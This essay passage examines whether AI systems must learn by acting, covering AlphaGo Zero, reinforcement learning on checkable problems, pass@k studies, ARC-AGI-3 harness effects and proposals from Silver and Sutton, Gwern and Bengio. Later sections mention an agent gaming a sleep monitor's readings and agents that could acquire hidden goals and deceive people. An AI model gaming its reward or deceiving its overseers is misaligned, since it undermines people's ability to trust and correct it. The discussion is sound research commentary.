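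(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

where the sum runs over the possible moves, a. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on games between human amateurs. It predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. A network that predicts people's moves well also learns their mistakes. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but in their own table that network has the larger error.

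After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the program that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days then won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games. Master also relied on features that people had designed, so we can't conclude from this match that the human games held it back. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Only late in its training did it learn about "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early.

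Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. Silver and colleagues gave the program the exact rules, so it could look ahead without relying on a learned world model that might be wrong. Both players can see the whole board, every game ends with a clear winner, and losing does no harm. Games are also quick, whereas 4.9 million attempts at the pace of the T-shirt robot that Amin and colleagues trained would take about 30 years without a break.

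A Go program can start learning from random play because even random games produce a winner. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Language models avoid this problem by training on text before they learn by acting.

### How a language model learns from its own attempts

Researchers call the usual method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the answers. It works like this:

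1. Developers start with a model that has finished pretraining, and that has often also learned to copy worked solutions.
2. They give it a problem with a checkable answer, such as a calculation with a known result or a request for a program that must pass certain tests.
3. The model writes several separate solutions, often 8 or 16. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
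4. The checker gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the tokens of better-than-average solutions more probable and those of worse-than-average solutions less probable.
6. The adjusted model attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats.

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct solution is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Some versions then rescale these numbers. If all eight solutions are wrong, the average is 0, so every solution is average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

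This is interactive training, since the model learns from solutions it wrote itself. Like the passive game-playing agents that recovered once half their data came from their own play, it gets corrections for its own mistakes. But the interaction is very limited. In the simplest version, the model gets no outside feedback until it finishes a solution, and then only whether the answer was right or wrong. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step earns the full reward, so training makes the faulty step more likely too.

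### Success over many attempts

After this training, models do much better on mathematics and programming tests. They may have learned to solve new problems, or become more reliable at solving those they could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the models many attempts at each problem.

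Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A language model might solve problem A on 30 per cent of attempts and problem B on 5 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it might solve A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solve B.

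| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt and far worse if it gets a hundred.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the originals matched and then exceeded them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but reduced the share of problems the model could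 solve in 256 attempts.

Over many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that the original model rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound throughout. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance.

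Later studies also found that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from putting answers in the expected format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

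Developers limit how many tokens a model may write. Some models reach that limit before they answer, and an unfinished solution scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing in time, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. On physics problems, the average gains were 1.7 percentage points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from newly solved problems. The gain from newly solved problems did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

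Unfinished solutions can make a model look much less able than it is. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44 per cent and the trained models 68 per cent on the problems where training had helped most. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80 per cent on the same problems.

Yang studied models that had already learned to reason at length, in many cases by copying the solutions of stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Nearly all their training was also on mathematics. But physics was unfamiliar enough that a new, general way of reasoning would have helped there, and there was little sign of one.

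The line between reliability and ability is less clear in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027.

If practice raises the model's success on each step to 99 per cent, it will complete the task 37 per cent of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a task that nobody would have seen it complete before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on parts a model can already solve lets it construct long chains of reasoning that it did not produce before.

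### A puzzle the original model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a clearer case of a new ability. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The original solutions survived only as pictures, and the researchers invented a new programming language for the factories and new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

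A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 of its attempts at each of these puzzles. Ordinary training with rewards of 1 and 0 did not improve it, because every attempt earned 0. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 rounds of training, with almost no complete solutions.

Next they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 rounds, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model went on to solve all 100 test puzzles.

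It is hard to describe this as making an existing ability more reliable, unless a solution the original model might have found in a million attempts counts as an existing ability. By that standard, almost any text is within a model's ability. The result fits the earlier studies if training can build only on success that already happens sometimes. Partial credit gave the model smaller successes to build on, while the original reward gave it none. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, that reinforcement learning often needs a starting model that already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers.

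The new abilities also have limits, particularly on problems that need a new approach. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a model practised combining given numbers to reach a target, as in (5 + 7) × 2 = 24. It then solved problems with more numbers and found solutions with a structure it had not met in training. Sun and colleagues likewise found that models could often combine two practised skills, such as simulating a ball in a rotating box and simulating a rotating object. But the models did badly when a problem called for a different approach, such as noticing that a ball launched in a special way repeats its path forever. *OMEGA* (2025) reports success rates near zero on mathematics problems that require a new strategy, even after training had greatly improved performance on familiar ones.

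AlphaGo Zero did find new strategies, but it searched ahead before every move and played millions of games of Go. The language models in these studies made far fewer attempts at each kind of problem, usually without a search to help them improve on their first ideas. The difference in results may therefore be due more to how much each system explored than to a difference between Go and language.

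### Copying solutions or making one's own attempts

Copying good solutions, when they are available, can improve a model more than practice does. Yue and colleagues also tested a model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Unlike the models trained on their own attempts, it solved more problems than the original model no matter how many attempts both were given. In this study, passive training expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while interactive training mainly made it more reliable. However, DeepSeek-R1 had learned partly by reinforcement learning, so the model that copied it benefited from DeepSeek-R1's practice as well as its greater ability.

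*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compared copying example answers with reinforcement learning. The model had to explain what had gone wrong in the training of an AI model, in 1,877 invented cases. On the hard cases, copying 1,200 example answers raised its score from 0.311 to 0.785 out of 1, while a short trial of reinforcement learning without those answers raised it only to 0.314. A longer run of reinforcement learning after copying produced no detectable gain on familiar cases and a gain of about a third of a point out of 100 on unfamiliar ones.

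Even the longer run had only 60 rounds of training. On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, a run that short would have ended long before the breakthrough. Still, the experiment shows that practice adds little when the demonstrations are nearly perfect and the test resembles them.

Models that learn by copying examples can also generalise poorly. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model could combine skills in situations missing from its training. One version copied examples of the combined task and was right 10.5 per cent of the time. Another first learned the separate skills from examples, then practised combining them by reinforcement learning, and was right 36.9 per cent of the time. The copying model did better on problems like those in its training, which suggests that it had partly memorised the examples.

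A model that learns by copying depends on the quality and variety of the solutions it is given, while one that learns by practice depends on succeeding occasionally. In Go, human games were plentiful but imperfect examples, and practice games were easy to generate and always had a clear winner. For diagnosing failed training runs, Sagtani and Garg could supply almost ideal answers to copy. Most developers train a model by copying first and by practice second, so that it can already solve some problems when it starts practising.

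### Working out an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit organisation ARC Prize, gives a model simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to discover by playing what its moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it, whereas a mathematics problem includes everything the model needs in the question. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game.

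The score depends on both how much a model solves and how efficiently it plays. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A model that needs many more moves than that loses points, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that it solved 60 per cent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average person who took the test would score only 48 per cent on the public games.

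When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of its paper introducing the test. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a separate set of games that is not fully public. Both figures come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself.

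Astra also scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. In one version of this setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize described both scores as the best so far.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent. The harness has a large effect on the score. Even with its extra reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness.

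OpenAI had shown the same effect in July without changing the model. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the standard harness, where it lost its plans after every move and lost access to its earliest moves as the record grew. It scored 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history. Better memory therefore accounts for the whole gain.

The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in the same harness must come from differences between the models, which include much more than practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. To isolate the contribution of interactive training, researchers would need to use the same harness to test a version of Astra trained without it.

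Astra's training may have helped, but it also learned by acting during the test. It kept notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next, in a compact notation it had invented. Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of learning during use in much simpler agents, which had picked up a method of experimenting from recordings. Astra shows that a system that began by learning from text can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that they represent the complexity of the real world.

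### Research mathematics without a body

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 when the tier came out in July 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98 per cent of a corrected version with slightly fewer problems.

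Astra has no body, so this is strong evidence that a system can reach the level of these problems without one. It is weaker evidence that a system can do so without acting, because Astra's training included reinforcement learning. Mathematics, like Go, also has exact rules and answers that a program can check, so success in it is little evidence of whether a system could learn to use hands.

### The case for systems that act

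David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human records is approaching its limits. Developers have used up much of the best text, and a system that imitates people has no direct route to discoveries that people haven't made. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years and get their rewards from what happens in the world.

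They object in particular to training on people's opinions of an answer. Someone who reads a recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, whereas people who eat the cake can tell. A model trained only on the reader's guesses will never find a recipe that looks wrong but tastes excellent. They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, using a program to check each one.

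AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero both had a perfect way to check their results. Where no such check exists, an agent's reward has to come from some measurement, and the agent can improve the measurement without improving what it was meant to track. For example, an agent rewarded for a sleep monitor's readings might learn to make the monitor record more sleep than the person got. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting rewards in response to people's feedback. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act by themselves for long periods.

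The writer Gwern Branwen argues more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour agent AIs over tool AIs, because people slow decisions down. A tool AI gives answers for people to act on, as a map program suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. If a person's approval takes up half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed of the process.

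He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A learner that can choose its next example, decide how long to think or run a new experiment will need less data than one that can't. And an agent can always do what a tool does by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That last argument is sound for the best possible systems, but it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, or whether developers can train an agent to refrain from acting when it should. Gwern assumes the agent has enough data to learn this. His argument about intelligence also uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing which part of a sentence to concentrate on. Ordinary language models do this all the time without affecting anything outside themselves. A tool could still make these internal choices, but it couldn't gather new evidence on its own.

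### What a system that only answers would give up

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose building such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They fear that very capable agents trained to earn rewards or imitate people could acquire unintended goals and deceive people to pursue them. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it to help with research, or to estimate the risk that another AI system's proposed action would do harm and block the action if that risk is too high.

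A system like this could still learn from experiments. Its data could include records of people's interventions, and it could suggest new experiments for people to carry out. Waiting for people matters less when the experiments themselves take a long time. If growing a crop takes four months, an hour for a person to read and approve the plan hardly matters. But when finding a fault in a computer program requires thousands of quick changes, approving each change would take up nearly all the time. ARC-AGI-3 is like the second case, since a person would have to make every move for the system.

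The dispute over reinforcement learning bears on the rest of the cost. If practice mainly makes models more reliable, then developers could replace some of it by letting the system try again, provided that someone can check the results. In the task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would need about 26,000 attempts at the whole task for an even chance of completing it. But if a program can check every step and allow one retry, the success rate for each step rises to

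1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent,

which is as good as the model that had practised. Without such a check, the system would remain much less useful for long tasks.

If practice also creates abilities, as it seems to have done with the factory puzzles, a system that never practises would have to learn them from someone else's records. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that it could, since the model that copied DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained abilities that similar models hadn't gained from their own practice. But some other system would then have to do the practising. That might be acceptable if the other system could act only inside a puzzle or a proof checker. It would defeat the purpose if only a powerful agent acting freely on the internet could acquire the missing ability.

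Developers have already accepted some disadvantage of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026) describe how the companies temporarily paused parts of their reinforcement learning because of safety concerns.

Leaving out the interactive stage would not be enough to produce the kind of system Bengio and colleagues want. Gwern notes that GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could already imitate agents well. Its training text was full of people pursuing goals, and a model that predicts what such people do next can act much as they would once someone connects it to tools. Developers could therefore give up the benefits of practice and still get a system that behaves like an agent. Bengio and colleagues' proposal avoids this only if they can also train a system to use what people wrote as evidence about the world without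 adopting the writers' goals.
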